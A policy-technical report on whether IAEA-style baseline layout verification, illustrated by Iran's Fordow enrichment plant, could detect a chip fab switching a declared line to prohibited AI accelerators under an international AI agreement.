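# Reprogrammable chip fabs and fixed centrifuge cascades: what a layout baseline can verify

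## The argument from layout, and the terms it needs

In baseline layout verification, inspectors record an industrial plant's rooms, equipment and the connections between them, check that record against the owner's declaration, and return later to look for changes. Nuclear inspectors do this at uranium enrichment plants. Several proposals for international agreements on artificial intelligence would send inspectors into chip factories as well, which raises the question of whether the same method would work there.

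Suppose an inspector returns to an enrichment plant and a chip factory, and each has changed its product since the last visit. In the enrichment plant, the operator has joined two groups of centrifuges that used to run separately, so that uranium leaving one group now enters the other and comes out more enriched. The inspector compares the hall with the drawings and finds a pipe that isn't on them. The chip factory has switched from making phone processors to making chips for training AI systems. The inspector finds the same machines in the same places, with the same closed boxes of wafers moving along the overhead rails, and at first sight notices no difference.

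### Uranium, centrifuges and cascades

Natural uranium is almost all uranium-238. About 0.7 percent is uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction, and enrichment means raising that share. Most power reactors run on fuel enriched to 3 to 5 percent, while nuclear weapons typically use uranium enriched to around 90 percent.

A centrifuge is a tall, narrow rotor that spins uranium hexafluoride gas at very high speed. The heavier molecules drift towards the wall, which leaves the gas near the axis slightly richer in uranium-235. The machine sends out two streams, one slightly enriched and the other slightly depleted.

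A single centrifuge enriches uranium very little, so operators connect centrifuges in a cascade of stages, each enriching the uranium further than the last. Centrifuges within a stage run in parallel to handle more gas. Pipes carry the enriched stream forward to the next stage and the depleted stream back to an earlier one. Fresh gas enters the cascade at a feed station, and the enriched product and depleted "tails" leave at withdrawal stations.

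### Wafers, reticles and routes

A fab is a factory that makes chips on wafers, which are thin discs of very pure silicon, 300 millimetres across in advanced fabs. Each wafer carries many copies of the same rectangular circuit. Each copy is called a die, and it becomes a chip once it is cut out and packaged. A wafer has room for a few dozen very large dies or several hundred small ones.

The pattern on the die comes from reticles (also called photomasks). A reticle is a patterned plate whose image a lithography machine prints repeatedly across the wafer. A chip has many patterned layers, so each chip design needs a set of reticles, often dozens. The set determines where the transistors and wires go, and so whether the finished die is a phone processor or some other chip.

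Between one printing and the next, other tools deposit material, etch it away, heat it, polish it and measure it. A recipe is the stored settings, such as gas, temperature and duration, that one tool uses to process a wafer at one step. A route is the ordered list of steps, tools and recipes that a product follows through the fab, and an advanced chip's route has hundreds of steps or more. Wafers travel in lots, usually of up to 25. The manufacturing execution system (MES) is the software that stores the routes, tracks every lot and sends it to its next tool.

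A process node is a generation of chip-making technology, such as N5 at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. The node fixes features such as transistor structure and the rules for drawing wires, and any number of customers can design different products to fit it. This sharing creates a problem for a layout check. Most AI chips are made on versions of TSMC's five-nanometre node, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and some of the same processes also make smartphone chips.

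An AI accelerator is a chip built to multiply large matrices, or grids of numbers, which is most of the computation in training or running a neural network. It therefore has many units that multiply and add in parallel, and the leading accelerators also have stacks of fast memory beside the die in the same package.

Turning that description into a legal line takes some arithmetic. The draft treaty uses a measure called total processing performance, or TPP:

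TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add operations the chip can perform each second, in trillions. The factor of 2 counts the multiplication and the addition separately, and the bit length is the size of the input numbers, in bits. Nvidia's H100 accelerator performs 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers with the doubling already included, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or 15,824. United States export controls are also based partly on performance. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) lists the criteria as total performance, performance density and marketing for data-centre use.

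These criteria describe the chip or how it is marketed, not the building where it was made. Scher and colleagues concede that no bright line separates AI chips from other advanced chips, and their draft resorts to limiting the total computing power that anyone may gather outside monitored sites. In this report, a "prohibited AI chip" is one that an agreement forbids or caps, wherever the negotiators draw the line.

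### Why anyone would borrow the method

The most developed form of baseline layout verification is design information verification (DIV), in which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks on site that a nuclear facility matches the design its state has declared. The IAEA, which checks whether states keep their nuclear material in peaceful use, describes DIV in *International Safeguards in the Design of Enrichment Plants*, a 2019 guide for the people who design and run such plants.

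When a state decides to build a plant, it submits provisional design information on a standard questionnaire and updates it as the design becomes more definite. Inspectors may visit before any concrete is poured. They take photographs during construction, and on later visits they walk through with detailed building plans to confirm that the plant matches the plans and to look for features the plans do not show. These checks continue for the life of the plant. Once it is running, inspectors also get a limited number of unannounced visits to the cascade halls, where they look for rearranged piping, extra valves and new points for drawing off gas.

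Under the IAEA's standard agreements, the state must also submit design information for a modification as soon as it decides to make one, so an unreported pipe is a breach even if nobody has shown what the operator used it for. Much of the method's appeal is that the inspector only has to notice that the hall no longer matches the record, not catch the operator making something forbidden.

People thinking about AI would understandably want something similar, because advanced fabs, like enrichment plants, are few, large, expensive and hard to move. Both kinds of plant can also serve a purpose that an agreement permits and one that it forbids. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) calls the IAEA's mix of shared information and on-site inspection the gold standard in arms control. Scher and colleagues cite the agency's guidelines for building inspection-friendly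 facilities as a precedent for monitoring chip production.

A chipmaker also reveals less in a check of its rooms and machines than in a check of its designs and process settings, which are among its most valuable secrets. Enrichment companies worry about their secrets too, and the IAEA's guide suggests fixed inspection routes that hide proprietary technology but leave the necessary pipes in view.

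As of October 2026, there is no public sign of an international regime that inspects fabs to check whether they are making AI chips. Scher and colleagues say that the political will for the treaty they propose does not yet exist, and they leave the methods of monitoring fabs to an unwritten annex. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) likewise treats the monitoring of chip fabrication as something governments could arrange with manufacturers. Even a willing coalition might need years to set up inspections. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* points out that the IAEA's model inspection agreement came thirteen years after the agency's founding. Without a record of fab inspections, any judgement about how well a layout baseline would perform has to rest on reasoning from cascades, fab engineering and earlier treaties.

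### The argument in five steps

The argument for doubting that the method can be borrowed uses the term "declared line" for a set of fab tools that a state has reported to inspectors as making permitted chips.

1. What a cascade produces depends on the connections between its centrifuges.
2. Inspectors can see changes to those connections.
3. What a fab produces depends on its reticles, recipes and routes, and not on its layout.
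4. A layout baseline records layout and nothing else.
5. So a state can switch a declared line to prohibited AI chips, and a layout baseline will not reveal the switch.

Claims 3 and 4, about fabs, are enough to yield the conclusion. Claims 1 and 2, about cascades, explain why the method is useful in an enrichment plant, and so why its failure in a fab would be a loss. If claims 1 and 2 were false, the fab baseline would be no better. The enrichment plant would be a worse model than people suppose, and the gap between the two cases would shrink because the method would be less useful in the plant.

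Each premise can fail, or hold only in part.

Premise 1 is weaker the more an operator can get more highly enriched uranium out of a cascade without changing the piping. At least one case supports Premise 2. The IAEA's *Cascade Interconnection Change at Fordow* (2023) records that inspectors on an unannounced visit to Iran's Fordow plant in January 2023 found two cascades connected in an undeclared way. But whether a change is "visible" depends on how often inspectors visit and how much of the piping they can reach. The agency warns designers in its guide that flexibility in a plant, though useful to the operator, can make the working configuration harder to verify.

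Premise 3 claims both that reticles and recipes matter and that layout does not. Nobody doubts the first claim. The second is much stronger, and whether it is true is an engineering question. If an accelerator needs tools that a phone processor does not, or needs tools in very different proportions, a change of product could be visible on the factory floor.

Premise 4 is close to true by definition, but what counts as part of a layout is open to dispute. For example, a reticle storage cabinet is a piece of equipment in a room, but an agreement could write the baseline to include or exclude its contents. The conclusion depends on the narrower reading, which excludes them.

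The argument concludes only that a *layout baseline* would miss the switch. Someone who accepts all five steps could still think inspectors can check a fab by other means. Even in an enrichment plant, the IAEA does not rely on layout alone. Its guide puts nuclear material accounting at the core of safeguards, which means weighing and measuring uranium as it enters, sits in and leaves the plant. The guide adds cameras, seals, and samples of dust and gas that can reveal enrichment above the declared level.

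The sections that follow test each premise against the engineering and the inspection record.

### Switching, expanding and hiding

A state could use several methods to obtain more AI chips than an agreement allows, and arguments about chip verification often shift from one method to another.

Switching means using a declared line to make prohibited chips. Inspectors know about the building and the tools, and may have a complete and accurate record of both. The state need not convert the whole line, since it could run lots carrying the prohibited design among lots carrying the permitted one. The nearest nuclear counterpart is misusing a declared enrichment plant to enrich uranium beyond its declared maximum, which is one of the three offences the IAEA sets out to detect at such plants.

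This would matter even under an agreement that allowed AI chips to be made. The draft by Scher and colleagues permits their production only if monitors track each chip from the fab to a declared data centre, and it halts production at any fab where such tracking is not feasible. Such a fab could presumably continue making other chips. If it secretly resumed making AI chips, there would be no record of them. The draft also considers banning new AI chips altogether, and notes that someone would still have to confirm that working fabs were making only other kinds.

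Expanding means adding capacity to make more chips than the state has reported, either by installing more tools on a declared line or by fitting out an empty part of the clean room. The chips may be of the declared type, so the violation lies in the quantity, which matters wherever an agreement sets a ceiling (the draft treaty would allow an annual limit on AI chip production). Extra tools take up floor space, so a layout record covers them. The enrichment counterpart is running undeclared uranium through a declared plant to get extra product at the ordinary enrichment level.

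Hiding means building a secret fab. Inspectors have no baseline for a plant they have never entered, so detecting it requires other methods. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests looking for undeclared chip manufacturing from above, by its appearance and heat. Scher and Thiergart put more weight on the supply chain. They count fewer than twenty facilities that make cutting-edge AI chips, and they think tracking critical equipment, such as extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, could probably prevent covert production for years.

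The proposals themselves keep these tasks apart when they get down to particulars. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists surveillance for new fabs as one measure and inspection of fabs as another, and gives two examples of what an inspection might check: that a fab stays under a maximum number of chips, or that it makes only authorized designs. (Smuggling finished chips out of a monitored fab is a different offence again. It resembles the diversion of declared uranium, and the remedy is to track the chips.)

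They need to be kept apart because reassurance about one is often mistaken for reassurance about another. The chip supply chain is narrow, with a handful of companies and a single maker of the most advanced lithography machines, which is a good reason to think a secret fab would be hard to build. But that doesn't show what a known fab is printing this month. From here on, this report considers only switching, where the state has declared the line, every tool is where the baseline puts it, and the question is what is on the wafers.

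## How far piping fixes what a cascade produces

Each stage of a cascade enriches the gas only slightly, so the final enrichment depends on how many stages are connected in series. Adding centrifuges within a stage lets the plant process more gas each day but doesn't enrich it further. The same thousand machines could produce a lot of slightly enriched uranium or a little highly enriched uranium, depending mainly on how they are piped together.

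That is the case for premise 1, that a cascade's product depends on its connections. The arithmetic supports it, up to a point.

### Counting the stages

The calculation works with a ratio instead of a percentage. If x is the share of uranium-235 in the gas, then

R = x / (1 − x)

is the amount of uranium-235 relative to everything else, which is almost all uranium-238. Each stage multiplies R by about the same number, b, the enrichment factor per stage. (A percentage couldn't keep growing by a constant factor, because it would eventually pass 100.) After n stages, the ratio in the feed, Rf, has become Rf × bⁿ. Setting that equal to the ratio in the product, Rp, and solving for n gives the textbook relation:

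n = ln(Rp / Rf) / ln(b)

Suppose b is 1.2, a round number for illustration and not the performance of any particular machine. Its natural logarithm is about 0.182, and the relation then gives:

| Enrichment | Rf | Rp | Rp / Rf | Stages (n) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium (0.7%) to 4% | 0.00705 | 0.0417 | 5.9 | 9.7 |
| 4% to 20% | 0.0417 | 0.25 | 6.0 | 9.8 |

Each row comes to about ten stages. The first ten raise the share of uranium-235 by just over three percentage points, and the next ten raise it by sixteen. The IAEA classes uranium as highly enriched from 20 percent, so a cascade that makes reactor fuel already has about half the stages it would need to reach that level in one run.

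The relation does not account for the quantity of material. Because each stage sends only part of its gas forward, designers usually put many centrifuges near the feed point and fewer towards the product end. The relation also assumes that all stages perform equally well and that streams of different enrichment never mix, which is only roughly true of a real plant.

Still, the relation explains why an inspector cares about an extra pipe. An operator with a ten-stage cascade and natural uranium cannot reach 20 percent enrichment in one run. That would take ten more stages in series, and the obvious way to add them is to connect a pipe to a neighboring cascade.

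### The same pipes with richer feed

The stages, though, fix the ratio between product and feed, not the product's enrichment level. Ten stages at b = 1.2 multiply R by about 6.2 whatever the feed, so natural uranium comes out at a little over 4 percent uranium-235, and 4 percent feed comes out at a little over 20 percent.

An operator can collect the product in cylinders, carry the cylinders back to the feed station and run the gas through again. This is called re-feeding, and it requires no change to the piping shown in the drawings. It remains possible even though the operator must first build up a stock of product to use as feed, each pass yields much less material than went in, and a cascade designed for natural uranium works less efficiently on later passes.

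Iran's declared operations show how much the feed matters. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (22 November 2022) reports that most of the cascades at the Fordow enrichment plant could either enrich natural uranium to as much as 5 percent or enrich 5 percent uranium to as much as 20 percent. The agency did not say whether Iran would alter any piping to switch between the two. In February 2023, the IAEA reported that Iran had briefly fed its cascades at the Natanz enrichment plant with uranium already enriched to as much as 2 percent, instead of the usual natural uranium.

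Premise 1 should therefore say that what a cascade produces depends on both its connections and what the operator feeds into it. Comparing every pipe with the drawings would not reveal re-feeding. Detecting it requires checking what is in the cylinders.

### From questionnaire to inspection

The IAEA's procedure covers more than pipes, even on the side that deals with design.

In the annex on processes in its design information questionnaire for Fordow, Iran lists "modes of operation", which are ways of running the cascades, separately or joined, to make a given product from a given feed. According to the IAEA's *Iran Switches Mode of Production at Fordow* (2022), Iran had told the agency of three possible modes by October 2022. Iran added another the following month.

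Agency staff then examine the design information. They review the questionnaire to see whether it is complete and consistent, and to decide what checks the plant will need, such as where to take samples and how often to visit. They then carry out design information verification on site. If the plant matches the questionnaire, the agency sets its other safeguards accordingly.

Article 45 of Iran's safeguards agreement requires Iran to declare changes in design information. As the IAEA applies it, Iran must give notice early enough for the agency to adjust its checks before the change takes effect. The agency counts a change of operating mode as a change in design information, so the verified baseline at an enrichment plant includes how the operator intends to use the equipment as well as the equipment itself.

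The procedure worked well for one change at Fordow in 2022 and less well for another. The first began in June, when Iran started passivating a cascade of IR-6 centrifuges, one of its more efficient models, by running gas through the new equipment to condition it. Iran was recombining the enriched and depleted streams, so it collected no enriched uranium. The IAEA said Iran had not yet told it which mode of production would follow. Inspectors returned on 6 July, after passivation had ended, and found the cascade connected as Iran had declared. The IAEA reported that they adjusted the safeguards before leaving, and that Iran had still not started feeding the cascade for production.

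In November the IAEA had much less time. Iran said it would enrich uranium to 60 percent at Fordow in a letter dated 17 November, which reached the agency on the 19th. Staff made a preliminary examination of the new questionnaire on the 20th, production started on the 21st, and inspectors confirmed the new mode of operation on the 22nd. Iran had declared the change and the plant matched the declaration, but the agency had only two days between receiving the letter and the start of production, which was hardly enough to redesign its checks. It reminded Iran of the duty to give sufficient notice.

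A separate argument concerned modified Code 3.1, which requires states to share their plans for a new plant as soon as they decide to build it. Iran had stopped applying the rule, but the IAEA maintained that Iran could not suspend it on its own.

### Fordow, January 2023

The new mode joined two cascades of 166 IR-6 centrifuges each, which Iran had previously run separately. Together they took in uranium enriched to up to 5 percent and produced uranium enriched to up to 60 percent. On 25 November 2022, three days after confirming this arrangement, the agency told Iran that it would inspect Fordow more often and more intensively, and it did.

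On 16 January 2023, inspectors made an unannounced inspection, which can mean as little as two hours' warning. After they left that day, Iran changed how the two cascades were connected. Inspectors noticed the change at another unannounced inspection on 21 January. The cascades were still fed uranium enriched to up to 5 percent and still produced uranium enriched to up to 60 percent, as Iran had declared, but the IAEA described the connection between them as "substantially different" from the one in the questionnaire. Iran then told the agency when it had made the change.

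The published reports contain no diagram, but two footnotes in the IAEA's report of 28 February indicate that the 60 percent product came from one of the two cascades in the declared arrangement and from the other in the undeclared one. Iran had apparently swapped which cascade did the final enriching.

The agency wrote to Iran on 23 January that failing to declare the change in advance was inconsistent with Article 45. On 25 January it examined and verified the design information again, and by its account Iran supplied an updated questionnaire that reflected the new connection. (The report of 28 February gives 25 February as the date of an updated questionnaire, so there may have been two, or one of the dates may be wrong.)

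Iran denied that it had broken any rule. In a note that the IAEA circulated at Iran's request, *Communication datée du 6 février 2023 reçue de la mission permanente* (2023), Iran said that the questionnaire had fully described "mode 4" for months, including how the two cascades were connected and that they could run independently or coupled. It said that the inspector had misunderstood, that the misunderstanding had been cleared up on 25 January, and that the questionnaire had not changed. A spokesman for the Iranian Foreign Ministry also said that Iran had specified all its modes of enrichment and had done nothing new that required notice.

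These accounts conflict on whether Iran revised the questionnaire, and outsiders can't check because it is confidential. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (March 2023) still listed the change as inconsistent with what Iran had declared at the time. But if Iran was right that its description covered any coupling of the two cascades, then inspectors saw a real change in the piping that was not a breach, because the description was too loose. A state that wants freedom to change its plant has a reason to describe it that loosely.

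Fordow is strong evidence for premise 2, that inspectors can see changes to the connections. An inspector compared how the cascades were connected with the questionnaire and found a mismatch. That was enough for the agency to object, even though nothing about the declared feed or product had revealed the change.

A layout check compares the plant with the record only on the day of the visit, so an operator who reconnects two cascades after one visit and restores them before the next will pass both. In January 2023 the visits were five days apart. Had the second come a month later, the undeclared arrangement could have run for a month, or Iran could have reversed it before inspectors returned. Iran made the change within hours of an inspection, which might suggest that it expected a longer gap, but there is no public evidence of its reasons.

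The IAEA reported that Fordow produced 19.2 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride enriched to as much as 60 percent between 21 November 2022 and 13 February 2023. That averages a little under a quarter of a kilogram a day, or about 1.1 kilograms in five days, containing roughly half a kilogram of uranium-235. The agency usually treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as a militarily significant amount. At its rate of production then, Fordow could have made only a small fraction of that amount during a five-day gap, but a substantial fraction over several months. A larger plant would produce the same amount in proportionally less time.

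### Cascades built for quick change

One of the two IR-6 cascades had what the IAEA calls modified sub-headers. Headers are the pipes that carry gas to and from a whole cascade, and sub-headers are the smaller pipes that link them to groups of centrifuges. The agency said in mid-2022 that the modified sub-headers would let Iran change the operating configuration more easily. In the connection inspectors found in January 2023, this cascade produced the 60 percent uranium.

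The modified sub-headers had worried Western diplomats for some time. Dawn's *Iran escalates enrichment at underground Fordow N-plant, says IAEA* (July 2022) reported that they meant Iran could switch more quickly to enriching to higher levels. It added that an undeclared switch might go undetected for some time, because inspectors verified the plant's output only after a lag.

Hardware like this weakens the link between seeing the pipes and knowing the product. In a cascade with rigid piping, a new configuration means cutting, welding or bolting, which takes time and leaves marks. If the designers have already provided for several configurations, the operator may need only to open some valves and close others. An accurate drawing of the plant then shows every configuration it could run in, but not the one it is running in. Inspectors have to check the state of the valves as well as where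 they are, and that state can change back overnight. (A chip fab, which its owners design from the start to make many products, takes this much further.)

Inspectors detected the piping change at Fordow, which suggests that flexible piping doesn't defeat the method. But the faster a cascade can be reconfigured, the sooner the last inspection goes out of date, so the method requires more frequent inspections. At Fordow, the right to enter with two hours' notice mattered as much as the drawings did. Without frequent visits, inspectors with an accurate baseline would still have missed the change until they next checked the piping.

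Reactions to the case divided along these lines. The agency's director general told the board that the events at Fordow that winter showed it could detect and report operating changes promptly. The Arms Control Association's *Iran Agrees to Increase Nuclear Transparency* was gloomier, saying the events highlighted the risk of limited monitoring. The two readings are compatible. The agency caught the change quickly, having stepped up its visits two months before, but by then it had lost much of the equipment that might have shown what was happening between visits.

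### What the pipes cannot show

Material accounting, the core of the IAEA's safeguards, rests on a simple equation:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts) − (shipments + closing stock)

If records and scales were perfect, the recorded amount of uranium would match the measured amount unless some had gone missing. In practice, scales have errors and some uranium stays in the pipes, so inspectors ask whether the difference is larger than measurement error can explain.

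Accounting also gives inspectors evidence about enrichment, because uranium-235 has to balance as well as total uranium. If a plant takes in 1,000 kilograms of natural uranium, which contains 7 kilograms of uranium-235, and its tails are 0.3 percent uranium-235, it will make about 108 kilograms of product at 4 percent enrichment but only about 20 kilograms at 20 percent. An operator who declared the 4 percent run but secretly made 20 percent product would be about 88 kilograms short. Hiding the shortfall would take false records or other uranium to put in the cylinders, and neither would work for long if inspectors weighed and sampled the cylinders.

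The agency would expect to catch re-feeding through the accounting records. Re-feeding leaves the pipes the same, but the operator has to take uranium out of one set of cylinders and put it in at the feed station, which changes the recorded weights and enrichment levels.

Accounting can reveal problems that a drawing of a plant's layout would not show. In 2022 Iran transferred what it declared to be 302.7 kilograms of natural uranium, in metal and solid waste, to a conversion plant at Isfahan and dissolved it there. The amount the IAEA could verify differed from the amount Iran had declared, and Iranian officials confirmed the discrepancy in February 2023.

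Inspectors also measure enrichment directly. They can take gas or solid samples from a product cylinder and send them to a laboratory, which is slow but precise. At Natanz the agency also had an online enrichment monitor, which measured the gas without an inspector having to take a sample.

For swipe samples, inspectors wipe a surface with a cloth and analysts look for individual particles of uranium. Because tiny amounts escape and settle, a cloth can pick up traces of enrichment that happened weeks earlier and no longer shows in any cylinder. On 22 January 2023, the day after they found the changed connection at Fordow, inspectors took environmental samples at the point where the plant samples its product. Some particles contained as much as 83.7 percent uranium-235, far above the declared 60 percent.

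Iran answered that "unintended fluctuations" might have occurred when it started 60 percent production in November, or while staff were replacing a feed cylinder. On 26 February inspectors sampled the cylinder that had collected the 60 percent product since production began, and found that its contents were enriched to no more than 60 percent. Discussions were continuing at the end of February. In May 2023 the agency told its board that Iran's explanation was not inconsistent with the evidence and that it had no further questions at that stage.

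On Iran's account, the enrichment level temporarily overshot by more than 20 percentage points because of how the plant was running, without any change in piping. This is another reason not to infer a cascade's product from its drawings alone. The cloth picked up an enrichment level that could not be seen from the connections. The day before, a look at the connections had exposed a change that did not show in the feed or product.

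Seals and cameras cover the time between inspectors' visits. A seal on a container or a valve shows whether anyone has opened it, and a camera records who came and went. Without them, inspectors must either visit more often or accept longer gaps in their knowledge.

Iran had removed much of this coverage before the events at Fordow. Under its 2015 nuclear agreement with six world powers, it had accepted more monitoring than its ordinary safeguards agreement requires. It stopped applying these extra measures in February 2021, and from then on the agency could not see the recordings from its monitoring equipment. In June 2022, at Iran's request, inspectors removed the equipment, including 27 cameras and the enrichment monitor at Natanz. Ordinary safeguards continued, and the agency kept regular access to the enrichment plants but lost the right to daily access on request.

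The loss of monitoring did the most damage outside the cascade halls, in the workshops that make centrifuges. By February 2023, the IAEA had been unable to verify Iran's production and stock of centrifuges for two years. It said that if full monitoring resumed, it would need considerable time to establish a new baseline, and even then it could not rule out that Iran had built far more centrifuges than inspectors had previously seen at the declared sites. A verified record of Fordow would not help, because any extra centrifuges might be in an undeclared building.

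### Access since June 2025

All of this depends on inspectors getting in, and at Iran's enrichment plants they no longer do.

Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites from 13 June 2025, and on 22 June the United States struck three of them, including Fordow. The IAEA stopped its verification work when the attacks began and withdrew its inspectors at the end of the month. In September it agreed with Iran on a procedure for their return, but Iran declared the agreement void on 20 November, according to an unofficial text of a later agency report in Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), an article on an Iranian news site. On 19 November, the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, told the board that inspectors had carried out inspections and design information verifications at many of the undamaged facilities since the withdrawal.

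A new war broke out on 28 February 2026, with further strikes on nuclear facilities. Inspectors visited the Bushehr nuclear power station in September but no other site, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*, which covers the agency's report of 13 November. The agency said in that report that it could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared nuclear material in peaceful use. This reflects missing information, not a finding that Iran has diverted any material. The agency last estimated Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent in June 2025, at about 440 kilograms, and does not know where the material is now.

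*West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026), a Reuters report of 19 November, says the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" over the bombed sites. Iran told the IAEA that inspections could not resume while the American military threat remained, according to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026). On 29 November, Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said the agency could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the attacks, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026).

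The agency has years of design information on Fordow, though all of it describes the plant before the bombing. It has almost nothing on a newer enrichment plant at Isfahan, which Iran declared on 12 June 2025. Inspectors were due to visit the next day, when the attacks began. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) reports that the agency still lacks the plans and does not know the plant's exact location or whether it holds any nuclear material.

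## How a fab changes from one chip to another

In a cascade, pipes carry gas from each stage to the next, so the piping fixes the order of the stages. A fab has pipes for gases, chemicals and water, but its wafers travel between tools in closed boxes, which can go to any tool able to process the wafers inside. This difference is the basis for Premise 3, that a fab's product depends on its reticles, recipes and routes and not on its layout.

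### Why the floor plan doesn't give the order

Fabs build a chip one layer at a time, and the wafer returns to the same kinds of tool for each layer's deposition, lithography (on machines called scanners), etching, cleaning and polishing. Engineers call this re-entrant flow.

A fab with its tools lined up in the order of the steps, as in a car plant, would need a separate scanner for every patterned layer. Semiconductor Engineering's *Battling Fab Cycle Times* gives a University of California, Berkeley, equipment list for a theoretical fab that starts 50,000 wafers a month. It includes 50 scanners, 40 etching machines, 30 machines for one common kind of deposition and 18 ion implanters. If each chip had 60 patterned layers, some layers would have to share a scanner, and the scanners would have to make three million passes a month, or about 2,000 each per day. Scanners are also very expensive,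 which pushes manufacturers to keep them as busy as possible, according to *On Scheduling a Photolithography Process Containing Cluster Tools* (2017).

Fabs therefore usually group tools by function, with scanners in one area, etchers in another and furnaces in a third. The machines within a group may be identical, in which case a lot can go to any of them (*Scalability of Reinforcement Learning Methods for Dispatching in Semiconductor Frontend Fabs*, 2025). The same lot returns to a group many times. Wafers at quite different stages of manufacture therefore compete for the same machines (*Hybrid ASP-based multi-objective scheduling of semiconductor manufacturing processes (Extended version)*, 2023).

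Factory scheduling researchers distinguish a flow shop, where every job visits the machines in the same order, from a job shop, where each job can have its own order. They often class a fab as a "complex job shop" because lots also revisit machines and some tools process several lots at once.

A drawing of a fab shows a bay of scanners and a bay of etchers, which is consistent with any product made with those tools. The fab's manufacturing execution system (MES) stores the order of the steps.

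### Two lots on the same tools

Suppose one lot of 25 wafers will become phone processors. A deposition tool finishes coating them with an insulating film and reports this to the MES. The next step in the lot's route is to print the pattern for a layer of wiring.

The lot joins a queue. When a suitable scanner comes free, a dispatching program lists the lots that could run on it and picks one. It may simply take the lot that arrived first or the one with the earliest due date. Some fabs use more elaborate methods. *Event-Driven Reinforcement Learning Enables Long-Horizon Control in Semiconductor Fabrication* (Yeganeh, Shekari and colleagues, 2026) trained a program to make these choices across a whole simulated fab while keeping within physical limits, such as how long a wafer can wait before it starts to corrode.

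An overhead vehicle then carries the lot's box to the scanner. In a large fab, the overhead rail can be up to 10 kilometres long, with several hundred vehicles on it. The scanner reads the box's identity tag, the MES confirms that the right lot has arrived, and the scanner loads the recipe for this product at this step. The recipe specifies a reticle, which comes from storage in its own pod if it isn't already in the scanner's internal rack. The scanner checks the reticle's code, clamps it and prints its image across each wafer in turn.

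Each wafer spends about a minute under the scanner, but the box may have to wait 45 minutes for the whole lot to finish. The wafers are then etched, cleaned, filled and polished, with a new queue and a new recipe at each stop, before they return to lithography for the next layer.

Now suppose the next lot in the queue contains AI accelerators made on the same node. The same vehicle can bring it to the same scanner an hour later. These things differ:

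- **The reticles.** The accelerator has its own plate for almost every patterned layer.
- **The scanner's settings.** Its recipe names different reticles and may adjust the exposure. It also sets where each image lands. Current scanners print an area of up to 26 by 33 millimetres at a time, which a large accelerator die can nearly fill. Eight or so phone processors of 100 square millimetres would fit in the same space.
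- **Some other recipes.** Etching and polishing depend partly on how densely the pattern covers the wafer, so engineers may change a time or a pressure.
- **The route.** The accelerator may need more layers of wiring or a different choice of transistor options. *Flow Shop Scheduling with Stochastic Reentry* (2026) treats each layer as another pass through the same machines, with the number of passes depending on the chip's architecture or function.
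- **Measurement and testing.** Inspection tools look at different points on the wafer, and the finished dies need a different electrical test.
- **The MES entries.** The lot has a different product code, and perhaps a different customer and priority.

The two lots can share everything else, including the boxes, the rails, the tools and the many recipes that are specific to the node rather than the product. Fabs don't publish how many recipes differ between two chips on the same node.

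The entry about routes qualifies premise 3. If one product makes more passes through some tool groups than another, a fab designed around it might have a different mix of tools. The next section considers whether that mix would reveal a switch. Even with a different mix, the floor plan wouldn't fix the order of steps for either product.

### The software, and who can change it

A production plan reaches a tool through the MES, the dispatching program and a recipe management system, which stores approved recipes. An equipment integration layer connects these systems to the tools, which come from many manufacturers and may differ in age by decades.

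The tools and the factory's host computer communicate through standards published by SEMI, the chip industry's trade association. Porsche Consulting's *From Hype to Impact*, a white paper produced with SEMI and several suppliers of fab software and equipment, traces their development. In the early 1980s, SECS-I and SECS-II gave tools and hosts a common structure for messages sent over a serial cable. In the 1990s, HSMS moved the messages to ordinary computer networks, and GEM standardised how a tool's state and behaviour are described. The move to 300-millimetre wafers brought the GEM300 suite, which covers how fabs automatically handle boxes of wafers, track individual wafers and manage processing jobs. The later EDA standards add a separate high-speed channel for collecting data from the tool.

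The MES can use these connections to check a tool's condition and send it a recipe. The messages a scanner receives for an accelerator lot differ from those for a phone lot only in a few identifiers and settings.

Adding a product is much easier in this respect than adding a tool, because a new product on existing tools uses connections that already work. The white paper says that connecting new equipment often takes weeks or months because manufacturers implement the standards inconsistently. Software alone can also change how lots move around a fab. Flexciton, which supplies scheduling software and contributed to the white paper, reports that its program raised lot movements through lithography by 9 percent at a Seagate wafer fab by changing the schedule and not the machines.

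Fabs don't publish who can edit what, but process engineers usually write and tune the recipes for their tools, while integration engineers, who make the steps work together, usually maintain the routes. Production planners usually decide which products to start and which lots to hurry. A change to a production recipe normally needs someone else's approval, and the fab keeps earlier versions, because one wrong setting can ruin many wafers.

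These people work for the operator. Their controls are meant to prevent mistakes and protect trade secrets, and they offer little protection against managers who want to make a prohibited chip, since those managers can approve the change. Fewer people may also be involved in future. Critical Manufacturing, which sells an MES, expects AI agents to start making and carrying out some decisions inside these systems, within limits the fab sets.

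### What software cannot supply

A fab can change products with a few keystrokes, but only if somebody has already done a great deal of physical work.

The new chip first needs a finished design that follows the rules of the node the line runs. A design drawn for another company's process, or for another node at the same company, needs extensive rework. The handover of a finished design for manufacture is called a tape-out. TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, said on the *Q1 2024 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2024) that customers needed somewhat longer to prepare for tape-out at the company's two-nanometre node, N2, because the technology was so complex.

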